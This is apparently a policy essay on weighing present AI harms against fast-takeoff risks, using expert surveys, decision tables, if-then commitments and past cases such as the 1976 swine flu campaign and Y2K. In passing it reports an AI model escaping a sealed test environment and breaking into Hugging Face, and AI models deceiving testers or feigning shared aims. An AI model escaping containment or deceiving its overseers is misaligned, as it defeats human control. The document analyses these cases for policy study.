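Applying the result to politics raises a bigger problem. Survey respondents can rate every harm as serious without having to choose between them, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence has one month less to spend on fraud. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

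The evidence on legislators consists mostly of examples. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, although he issued it in a year full of warnings about extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the authors aren't all neutral. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned policymakers against letting them distract from cyberattacks and abuse images.

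More recently, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that American states had passed a record number of AI bills while federal policy moved towards deregulation. These examples show that governments can talk about extinction and still act on present harms, but not whether they would have done more about those harms without that talk.

Donors don't seem to have switched in large numbers between funding work on present harms and funding AI safety. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big funders of AI safety, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had supported the field for a long time, and that few new donors had arrived as AI became well known.

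The complaint looks most plausible in newsrooms. Hubinger's post about extinction had 37 million views by the time Marcus reproduced it, and Ball describes interviewers who didn't know how to question such claims. But we don't know whether those readers would otherwise have read about AI at all.

### Do they help the industry?

Investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, just as warnings about extinction became common. Marcus would attribute the growth to the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues think it more likely that the success of ChatGPT caused both, and they find no evidence that the warnings attracted the investment. They also note that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers accused the company of using restrictive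 agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. That would be odd if the company profited from fear, although a company might want the public to be in awe of a future superintelligence and still want to hide the faults in its current product.

Ball is less convincing when he treats extinction by AI as a story the industry imposed. Good was writing about the control of ultraintelligent machines in 1965, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book. Ball's point about responsibility is much better. In 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a test environment that was meant to be sealed and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many reports said the AI had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and that its engineers had accidentally left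 the model a route to the internet. If people imagine the software as a runaway criminal, they may forget to ask what the company did wrong.

Some funders also have financial ties to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects funders to give in 2026. By 1 November it had not published a list of its grants for making society more resilient to AI. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies but by default donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees recommend. This is a sensible precaution, but it also makes money for bed nets depend partly on the value of AI companies.

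A warning can benefit a company and still be true, so we learn little about the chance of catastrophe from knowing who profits from the warnings, though it is a good reason to ask for evidence from people who don't profit. Advocates should worry more about whether Marcus is right that the warnings attract investment, because the extra money could speed up the development they want to slow down.

### Twenty-four risks on one scale

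Most surveys ask about either catastrophe or present harms, so their answers are hard to compare. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put both on one scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated how bad each risk was likely to be by 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They rated each risk twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections against AI, then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

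These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new protections | Chance with pragmatic protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
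| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

False information is a present harm, and it scored only 0.05 points below AI with dangerous capabilities. Cyberattacks and the concentration of power are also happening now and could become much worse. When all the experts could name their three greatest concerns, they chose weapons and cyberattacks most often, but only 27 percent did so. The panel didn't divide the risks into real and speculative ones, though people on both sides of the public argument tend to.

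The percentages look alarming next to earlier forecasts because Saeri and colleagues set a much lower bar for catastrophe. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage of similar scale to something like democracy. These thresholds aren't equivalent, since at $7 million per life, a million deaths are worth $7 trillion, or 70 times the financial threshold. An expert on false information may have been thinking mainly of money or politics while an expert on weapons was thinking of deaths. The 21.5 percent therefore can't be multiplied by 5 billion lives to estimate expected deaths. The experts also rated severity only for risks in their own field, which people may take more seriously than outsiders do.

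The fall between the last two columns is more useful than the ranking for deciding where to spend. The experts thought that ordinary protections would take about 10 points off the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and about 7 off the chance from concentrated power. They expected the chance of catastrophe from environmental harm and from unemployment, which critics often mention, to stay above 10 percent even with protections. These estimates are some evidence against the claim that we know how to fix present harms but not future ones. However, larger risks have more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the bigger drops reflect this or a real difference in how easy the risks are to reduce. They also deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so different experts may have imagined different policies, and nobody estimated what those policies would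 cost. The study doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve, and a fast takeoff wasn't one of the 24 risks.

### Shared measures and real conflicts

A single AI model can write malware, produce disinformation and help someone design a weapon. Saeri and colleagues infer that protections built into the model, such as filtering its answers or guarding it against theft, could reduce many of these risks at once. Better security at OpenAI would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, whether one blames a rogue AI or a careless company. Critics and advocates can also agree on outside regulation, since Marcus distrusts self-regulation as much as most people who fear extinction do.

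Work on present harms may also count as preparation. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other existential dangers worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer believe official warnings would probably handle any emergency badly, including a fast takeoff. The paper proposes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so it is unclear how much this matters.

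Other choices do involve a conflict. Someone worried about discrimination may want a company's engineers to remove biased material from its training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to reduce the main danger and want them to work on controlling the model instead. A law that covers only the largest models does nothing about a small program that makes deepfakes. Newsom similarly justified his veto by arguing that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive. Legislators can pass a law for each problem, but they have limited time, and regulators have a limited number of experts to hire.

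People also disagree about whose problems should come first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticizes wealthy people in rich countries for trying to reduce future suffering while ignoring existing suffering elsewhere. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would kill many of the world's poor, so preventing one would help them too. But money spent on bed nets would protect a family in a malarial region this year, and that family has no say in whether the money goes to bed nets or AI safety.

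## Choosing what to prepare and when to commit

A government that takes a fast takeoff seriously can still do too much too soon. It might start with a small programme and expand it if the evidence becomes more worrying, or act at once as though the takeoff were coming. Models like Jones's address total spending but leave out this choice about timing.

### Three options and two futures

A hypothetical government has three options. It can do nothing. It can prepare in stages, paying now for tests of AI systems, emergency plans and trained staff, and leaving bigger steps for later. Or it can commit fully, with a crash programme of safety research and strict limits on what AI companies may build. The table gives illustrative losses, in arbitrary units, that include the cost of preparing and the damage from a takeoff.

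| | Loss if no takeoff comes | Loss if a takeoff comes | Expected loss if the chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Prepare in stages | 5 | 600 | 34.75 |
| Commit fully | 60 | 400 | 77 |

If the chance of a fast takeoff is *p*, the expected loss is 1,000*p* from doing nothing, 5 + 595*p* from preparing in stages and 60 + 340*p* from committing fully. Doing nothing and preparing in stages are equally good when

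1,000*p* = 5 + 595*p*

which gives *p* = 5/405, or about 1.2 percent. Preparing in stages and committing fully are equally good when

5 + 595*p* = 60 + 340*p*

which gives *p* = 55/255, or about 22 percent. Anywhere between those two figures, preparing in stages has the lowest expected loss.

Someone who puts the chance at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 20 should therefore choose the same policy. The economists' 14 percent for the rapid scenario also falls inside the range, though it isn't an estimate of the chance of a takeoff. Christiano's one in three is above the range, so on these numbers he should favour full commitment.

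In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. They object to the probabilities, as in their earlier essay, and also to the other entries, because we may not even know whether a policy would help or harm. Using a range of probabilities doesn't answer the second objection. For example, if full commitment would cut the loss from a takeoff to 200 instead of 400, it would become the best choice at about 12 percent, and so would be the best choice at the economists' figure.

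### Rules that do without probabilities

People who distrust every estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff sometimes use decision rules that don't need one. Under *maximin*, they choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst results here are losses of 1,000, 600 and 400, and full commitment is the maximin choice because its worst loss is 400.

Under *minimax regret*, the government chooses the option whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest. Regret is how much more the government loses than it would have lost if it had known the future when it chose.

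| | Regret if no takeoff comes | Regret if a takeoff comes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Prepare in stages | 5 | 200 | 200 |
| Commit fully | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Minimax regret also favours full commitment. But both rules would still favour it if the chance of a takeoff were one in 80 billion, which is a good reason not to rely on them. Maximin is also barely affected by the loss from committing fully when no takeoff happens. It would favour full commitment even if that loss were 590 units, almost ten times the figure in the table. Minimax regret is less extreme and would favour preparing in stages once the loss passed 200.

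Ord, interviewed in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), lists minimising regret among the 14 most common mistakes people make about when advanced AI will arrive. Some people, he says, avoid long projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI made years of work obsolete. Fear of regret leads them to prepare less, whereas in the table minimising regret means preparing as much as possible. The result depends on which disappointment people imagine, and in both cases the feeling doesn't show whether the decision was good.

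### What a warning is worth

At a 5 percent chance of a takeoff, the government's best option without more information is to prepare in stages, with an expected loss of 34.75. With a perfect warning, early enough to act on, it would commit fully if a takeoff were coming and do nothing otherwise, so its expected loss would be 5 percent of 400, or 20. The warning is worth the difference, 14.75, which is nearly three times what the staged programme costs.

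Real warnings miss some dangers and raise false alarms. The next table keeps the 5 percent chance and varies the quality of the warning.

| Takeoffs the warning catches | False alarms when no takeoff is coming | Chance of takeoff after an alarm | Chance after no alarm | Value of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 100% | 0% | 14.75 |
| 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.16% | 3.05 |
| 80% | 20% | 17% | 1.30% | 0 |

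If the false alarm rate is 10 percent, an alarm pushes the chance above 22 percent, and the government commits fully. If no alarm comes, the chance drops just below 1.2 percent, and the government does nothing. If the false alarm rate is 20 percent, neither result moves the chance across a threshold. The government would prepare in stages with or without an alarm, so it should pay nothing for the warning. Before funding an early-warning test, it makes sense to ask what anyone would do differently after each result.

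### Keeping options open

It can be worth delaying an irreversible decision to learn more. Suppose a dam would bring in $20 million but permanently flood a valley that is equally likely to be worth nothing or $30 million to later generations. Building now gains $5 million on average. If scientists will soon learn what the valley is worth, the government can wait and build only if the valley turns out to be worth nothing, which gains $10 million on average. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay costs more than $5 million.

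Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. The idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and to separate work by Claude Henry the same year. The OECD uses the more exact term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a similar problem for technologies such as generative AI, which could speed up growth but may do harm that society only gradually learns about. In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Surprisingly, if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, presumably because a more powerful technology does more harm if it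 turns out badly. Unregulated companies adopt the technology at the wrong pace when other people bear part of the damage. A single rule for every industry would help but generally wouldn't be enough.

Waiting is less useful if we learn little from it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. With AI, engineers find many faults only by building systems and watching people use them, so a country that stopped all development would also slow its learning. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that in an all-or-nothing choice, keeping the option open can't be worth more than the information itself, so we gain nothing by waiting for a warning that wouldn't change the decision.

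Irreversibility can count against either side of the AI debate. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't recall the copies. But a government may also find it hard to close a licensing agency once it exists, and nobody can recover the years lost by doing nothing. An advantage of the staged programme in the table is that the government can expand or cancel it.

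### When waiting fails

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough. Suppose the government does nothing until it gets a completely reliable warning, and then has time only for hurried measures that cut the loss from 1,000 to 900. At a 5 percent chance, its expected loss is 45, compared with 34.75 if it prepares in stages. Waiting would be better only if the late measures brought the loss below 695, which means the government would need enough time to get about half the benefit of full commitment.

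Much of the useful work takes too long to leave until a takeoff has begun. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate and that even superintelligent AI might not speed this up much. Political terms last for years, and replacing a bad leader can take months or longer. People who will have to make decisions during a takeoff may need to learn the background before it starts. If the takeoff lasts 18 months, as in Gan's model, work on a law that takes two years to write and enforce has to start before the takeoff does.

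Ord adds in *Broad Timelines* that forecasters probably won't agree on when AI will transform the world until it is already happening, when only crude emergency measures will be left. He also warns ministers against using the uncertainty to believe whichever date suits them. He compares such a minister to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If experts say there is a 20 percent chance of an eruption next year, the mayor can't carry on as usual just because the volcano may well not erupt.

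This argument doesn't justify every early measure. If a government can buy protective equipment in a month and will have two months' warning, it can wait for the warning before buying. It needs to start early on the part of its preparations that takes longest, even if that part is cheap and dull.

### Commitments that tests trigger

One way to postpone expensive steps without forgetting them is to agree in advance on what will trigger them. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments of the form "if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place". Under such a commitment, a developer whose protections aren't ready would delay releasing or developing the model.

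Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide someone with a college education but no relevant expertise through making a chemical or biological weapon in six months with about $50,000. If that person would have more than perhaps a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the company may release the model only with safeguards that stop determined users from getting this help. It must also store the weights securely enough that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A company that can't do both should not even keep the model.

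If no dangerous model appears, the commitment requires little beyond the tests, so people can accept it even if they disagree about when such a model will appear, or whether one ever will. The commitment also gives a company a reason to hire security staff before it needs them. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published policies of this kind by 2024.

Testing for the trigger is the hard part. Nobody can safely run the most informative experiment, which would have novices try to build the weapon with the model's help. Testers usually set the model easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly is probably far from dangerous, unless the testers failed to get its best performance out of it. But if it does well, they still don't know whether it could guide a novice through the real work. Karnofsky suggests a safety margin, so that the protections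 start when test results indicate that the capability is close. A margin catches more real dangers but also causes more false alarms, which can make an alarm useless as a guide to bigger decisions, as the table of warnings illustrates.

A fast takeoff needs a different trigger. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that anything serious is happening, so they propose choosing the trigger beforehand, such as when AI has automated half of the labour of machine-learning researchers. If people still did the other half at their old pace, research would go at most twice as fast, which would leave some time to act. However, companies would have to measure this honestly and tell outsiders, and it isn't obvious how to count half of a researcher's labour.

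A promise can also fail because nobody keeps it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that people writing such promises in 2020 would have called for a pause once AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' aims. AI models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. The comparison is a little unfair, since no company made that promise in 2020, and a model that deceives its testers in a laboratory may be too weak to do much harm. But it suggests that people get used to each alarming result and raise the threshold for pausing.

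Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and wants regulation to replace those promises. He also suggests an escape clause that would free a company from its promise if a rival that hasn't made one is close to building a more capable model. The clause is reasonable for a careful company in ordinary times, but in a fast takeoff several companies might fear such a rival at once, and their promises could lapse when people most needed them.

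In 2024 Karnofsky thought regulators might be able to start using tested commitments in about two years. But he warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be good enough to contain them. A government that worries about an early takeoff shouldn't rely on these commitments alone.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient to whatever happens. They follow the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens in defining resilience as the capacity of a system to deal with harm, which includes acting before an accident or attack to limit the damage.

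They recommend funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government, building early warning systems, making companies report accidents, and protecting whistleblowers and the free press. They call these "no regret" policies because they should help no matter how AI develops. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes it harder to build a biological weapon, whether the buyer learned how from an AI or from a textbook.

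Side benefits can change the decision table a lot. Suppose the staged programme costs 5 units but also prevents 10 units of harm from ordinary crime and disease. Its loss without a takeoff is then −5, a net gain, so it beats doing nothing even if the chance of a takeoff is zero. Calling it "no regret" is still a little too strong, because the same money might have done more good elsewhere and reporting rules take up companies' time. But people who disagree completely about a fast takeoff can support the same measure if its benefits exceed its costs in ordinary years.

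Some resilience measures do carry risk, and the chance of a takeoff matters most for these. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour more competition in AI, including the open release of models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue such measures for now and be ready to change course, but a government can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

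In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan support their case with the history of computer security. Programs that find software faults faster than any human have been free to download for years, and they became mainly defensive tools because defenders used them too. Engineers responded to internet worms with better software and quicker repairs, without restricting access to computers. The transition was rough, and for a while teenagers could knock major websites offline. This history is good evidence about attacks that society survives and learns from, but weaker evidence about a fast takeoff, which might not allow a second attempt.

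Resilience also takes a long time to build, as two measures that Kapoor and Narayanan discussed in May 2026 illustrate. The first was a rumoured executive order under which AI companies would voluntarily have their models evaluated before release. It could start quickly because a president can issue an order without waiting for Congress, and it would give defenders some time to prepare for each model. The second was a letter in which members of Congress urged the federal government to coordinate better against AI-assisted cyberattacks. The letter contained only recommendations, and to act on recommendations like these, the government may have to pass laws, find money and get several agencies to work together. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the United States is not good at this.

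They rightly argue that the slow pace is a reason to start now. They are less convincing when they play down restrictions on the best models, arguing that these would delay other people's access by only a few months. A three-month delay hardly matters in a change that takes forty years, but it is a sixth of an 18-month takeoff.

### Groundwork for institutions

Some preparations would be wasted effort if superintelligent AI is coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs by hand, since AI might soon do this far faster. They think it makes sense to leave a problem to future AI unless the problem will arrive, or the chance to solve it will disappear, before AI can solve it.

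Some opportunities, such as the chance to agree on sharing power, may disappear. While neither the United States nor China knows who will build superintelligence first, both might promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country might well prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, because even a fifth would be enormous. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. It is hard, though, to make the loser confident that the winner will keep its promise.

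Smaller steps are easier. Many American and British civil servants who work on sensitive matters can't easily use the best AI models. Their governments could change purchasing rules and train these staff before an emergency. Companies could decide in advance what an AI should do if a president orders it to break the constitution. Countries could agree to a space treaty clause that takes effect only if an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

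If no takeoff comes, the civil servants will still have learned to use a helpful tool, and the treaty clause will never take effect. Drafting the clause will have taken some diplomats' time, and countries may have given up something else to get it. These losses are small compared with those from a crash programme, though diplomats who use up goodwill on a remote danger will have less of it when they have to deal with the next war.

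It is harder to know whether the preparations would work when needed. A company might rewrite an AI's instructions, or a government might ignore a treaty, as soon as following them became burdensome. Past preparations for other unlikely disasters offer some evidence of how often plans worked when disaster struck. For AI, a rehearsal could at least show whether officials know whom to call and have the legal power to act.

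### How preparation can do harm

The table assumes a fixed chance of takeoff, but preparing could change it. Staged preparation would reduce the damage from a takeoff by 400 units, but if it also raised the chance of one from 5 percent to more than about 7.6 percent, its expected loss would exceed the 50 units from doing nothing.

A race is one way this might happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading country, such as the United States with its allies, could build a big enough lead in AI to slow down safely during the most dangerous period, but its rivals would see only the lead. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord warns that China would have a strong incentive to attack first if it thought the United States was about to gain a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons. He also thinks American limits on chip exports may have encouraged China to build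 an industry that could overtake the West's by 2035.

Measures against an AI race can create other dangers. A single AI project, run by one government or a group of them, would face less pressure to cut corners on safety, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that whoever ran it might gain far too much power. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same objection to licences and bans on open models. They argue that if only a few companies are allowed to build advanced AI, only their staff have the access that much safety research requires, and thousands of products share the same weaknesses. Their example is the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

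Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about freedom. In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as something that could help criminals, limited its export and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking. The case shows that officials can mistake a protective technology for a threat, but not that they are making the same mistake about AI. The restrictions on encryption also proved reversible.

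Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society had a compelling case for lifting it, rather than a pause that ends automatically. He accepts that the moratorium could backfire if chips piled up and many companies waited just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. But a ban that lasted for years might come to seem normal and deter investors, and governments could also limit chipmaking machines.

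In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding finds it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do more good than harm, and thinks most supporters of a pause are overconfident. He also questions whether a future under human control would be good, since people might use advanced AI to cause terrible suffering. He doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause, but thinks other work is probably more valuable. This kind of uncertainty matters much more for a pause than for better accident reporting, because a mistaken pause would delay any benefits from AI.

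### Early takeoffs or slower futures?

If AI could transform the world in two years or in thirty, donors and researchers have to decide which future to prepare for. A common argument for focusing on the early one is that society would be least prepared for it, few people have worked on its problems, and there would be no later chance to do the work.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compares looking far ahead to being nearsighted, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. A researcher who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that companies build another kind. For this reason, Ord thought specific research done in 2014 might be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

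But other work is more valuable when done early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it should find out soon. Training is useful for longer when people do it early in their careers, and an hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of other people's work later. Some research has to be done in sequence, so hiring more people at the end doesn't help much. Ord concluded in 2014 that it was best to build up people, money and knowledge first, and to do most of the specific research later.

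The surveys he relied on put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. In *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, he gives his own median date for transformative AI as 2038. The expected date has hardly moved, but the time left has fallen from about 26 years to 12. That makes it easier to see what would help, and it gives recruits less time to recruit others. By his own reasoning, the balance should have shifted substantially towards specific work.

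Even so, Ord doesn't think everyone should prepare for transformative AI arriving next year. His 80 percent range for its arrival runs from 3 years to 100. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results loses only about a fifth of its expected value. A new research field or a career in government can easily be several times as valuable as the best short project, which more than outweighs that loss. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI safety may do too little to prepare for it arriving later.

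The one-fifth discount depends on Ord's own forecast. Someone who gives AI a 60 percent chance of arriving within five years should expect a five-year project to lose 60 percent of its value, and should choose it only if it would otherwise be more than two and a half times as good as a quick one. Such differences in forecasts explain much of the disagreement about careers and grants, even among people with the same values.

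Vinding, who thinks a fast takeoff unlikely, challenges the argument for early worlds more directly. He points out that work may be more likely to succeed in slower worlds, and less likely to do accidental harm. He concludes only that it isn't obvious that slower worlds deserve less of the work.

To compare preparing for an early fast takeoff with preparing for a slower transformation, we multiply the chance of each future by how much the work would improve it. Suppose the early takeoff has a 10 percent chance and the slower transformation has a 50 percent chance. Work that helps only in the early takeoff must then achieve more than five times as much there as other work would in the slower future to be the better choice. It might, if almost nobody else is doing it. But the short time that makes this work urgent also makes it harder to finish, test and put into use. Advocates who stress the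 urgency should explain what a team could complete in two years that would help.

Vinding also notes that it may seem easier to influence one powerful AI system than thousands, but only if we can tell in advance which one will matter. He would put more effort into institutions, public values and money that people can use later, when they know more. Ord gave similar advice in 2014, although the two disagree about how likely a sudden change is. Both would give some weight to preparations that don't depend on one date or one company.

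Ord recommends that people specialise. Someone who can improve a safety test this year should do it, and someone with a rare chance to lead a government department in ten years shouldn't give that up because AI might come first. A government or a large foundation can pay for both. He sees a danger that everyone will make the same bet, which is more likely when they all follow the same forecasts and news about AI.

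## Judging past preparations for unlikely disasters

Governments have often prepared for disasters that looked unlikely, and people tend to judge those preparations by whether the disaster came. Even a good precaution against a rare event will nearly always look like a waste of money by that standard. About 97 percent of American households go ten years without reporting a fire, so nearly everyone who buys a sprinkler could conclude that they never needed it.

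### Why a quiet decade proves little

Suppose a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening within ten years, and a programme halves that chance if it works. The chance of a decade without the disaster is 97.5 percent if the programme works and 95 percent if it doesn't. Someone who began with even odds on whether the programme works should be only 50.6 percent sure that it does after a decade without the disaster.

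Critics also learn little from a decade without a disaster. If they started out thinking that a 5 percent and a 0.05 percent chance of disaster in that decade were equally plausible, they should end it about 51 percent confident in the lower figure.

A fair judgment of a past preparation depends on what officials knew when they decided, or could easily have found out. It also depends on what the measure cost, what side effects it had, and what it changed compared with the best alternative, which may have been a different measure rather than doing nothing. It also matters whether officials could stop the measure once the evidence turned against it.

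### Swine flu in 1976

Early in 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught the flu. One left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. He had swine flu, the type of virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 50 million people. According to Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009), nobody had seen the virus in humans since the 1920s.

President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate nearly every American against swine flu. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, but the disease never reappeared (Neustadt and Fineberg, *The Swine Flu Affair*, 1978). Doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain–Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk at about one death for every two million people vaccinated, which implies about 20 deaths.

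The missing pandemic doesn't show that the campaign was a mistake. Suppose the danger had been a pandemic like that of 1968, which killed about 34,000 Americans, and that the campaign would have prevented a tenth of those deaths. It would then have saved 3,400 lives in a pandemic and cost 20 in any case, so on deaths alone it broke even at a probability of about 0.6 percent. (Nobody knew about the 20 deaths in March 1976, though officials did know that they couldn't rule out side effects.)

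But that calculation compares the campaign with doing nothing, and there was a better alternative. In a chapter called *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that making the vaccine and giving it to people should have been separate decisions. Manufacturers needed an answer within about two weeks because they had to buy eggs to grow the virus in, but the injections could have waited. David Sencer, who ran the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), put both decisions in one memorandum with one deadline. He could instead have proposed making the vaccine at once and starting injections only after a second outbreak of a given size.

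Waiting to vaccinate also carried a risk. Officials in states that doubted the plan later said they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak, but flu can spread a long way in that time. Neustadt and Fineberg admit that they are judging with hindsight, but they think waiting would have served the country well even if swine flu had returned. Stockpiled vaccine has option value because officials can decide later whether to use it.

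Sencer's advisers had reasoned that public health would suffer only if a pandemic came and there was no vaccination programme, so vaccinating people against a disease that never came would do no harm. This reasoning leaves out side effects and damage to the CDC's reputation, which Neustadt and Fineberg thought was severe. People who remember an agency for a false alarm may ignore a later warning that is correct.

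Officials suspended the campaign in December, but they had never agreed on what evidence would make them stop. Sencer and his superior were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. Nearly everyone had told Sencer that there would probably be no pandemic, but Ford heard only that one was possible, with a probability "unknown". He therefore had no estimate to lower as he learned more over the summer.

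### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 many computers might have taken the year to be 1900. American companies and governments spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* gives worldwide estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion. The faults that appeared were mostly small, such as late Medicare payments and double billing by credit card companies. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary.

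Countries that did much less also came through well. In September 1999 the committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Italy's official Y2K body had first met only that February, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. The economist Quiggin (2004) concludes in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted, and that for most systems, waiting for faults and then fixing them would have been enough.

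The committee offers several explanations for the good results abroad. Other countries relied less on computers, and late starters could use American tools and experience. Some set their clocks back or had staff ready to run things by hand. Quiggin finds the first explanation absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. The second is more plausible, but it also suggests that Australia, which spent about A$12 billion, could have waited and used those tools too. Not every country could have waited, since somebody had to make the tools first.

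Quiggin also argues that the evidence was already available in 1999. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 percent of failures to come that year and 65 percent later, so there should have been about twice as many still to come. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, which would imply none later. That inference is a little too confident. If failures happen independently and we expect an average of three in 1999, there is still a 5 percent chance of seeing none, and in that case we should expect five or six more later, though that would still be far from the collapse people feared.

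In late 1998 and early 1999, engineers expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machinery to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. The case for spending was therefore much stronger in 1998 than in late 1999. Repairing air traffic control and bank records was reasonable at either date, because a failure could have done great damage before anyone fixed it, but checking every office computer was much harder to justify.

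Officials and managers had little reason to make that distinction. They would be blamed for a failure if they had advised waiting, but if they overspent, they could say the spending had prevented one. Companies also feared lawsuits, especially in the United States. One of the few official defences of the cost came from a House subcommittee. According to Computerworld's *Congress fed Y2K spending justified*, it reasoned that the federal government's $8 billion wasn't wasted because private companies, which can't afford to waste money, had spent heavily too. But the companies had the same reasons to overspend, which weakens this defence.

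Some of the spending had lasting benefits, since organisations replaced old systems and often made their first accurate list of the computers they owned. Nobody has properly worked out how much of the cost those benefits offset.

### The search for asteroids

NASA's search for large asteroids is a much clearer success. It aimed to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide by 2008, because the largest of these could cause a global catastrophe. By 2010 astronomers had found about 85 percent and knew that none of them would hit the Earth within a century. The expected number of deaths from impacts had fallen from more than 1,000 a year to 91, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). These figures are averages over a very long time, in which most years bring no deaths and a very few bring enormous numbers.

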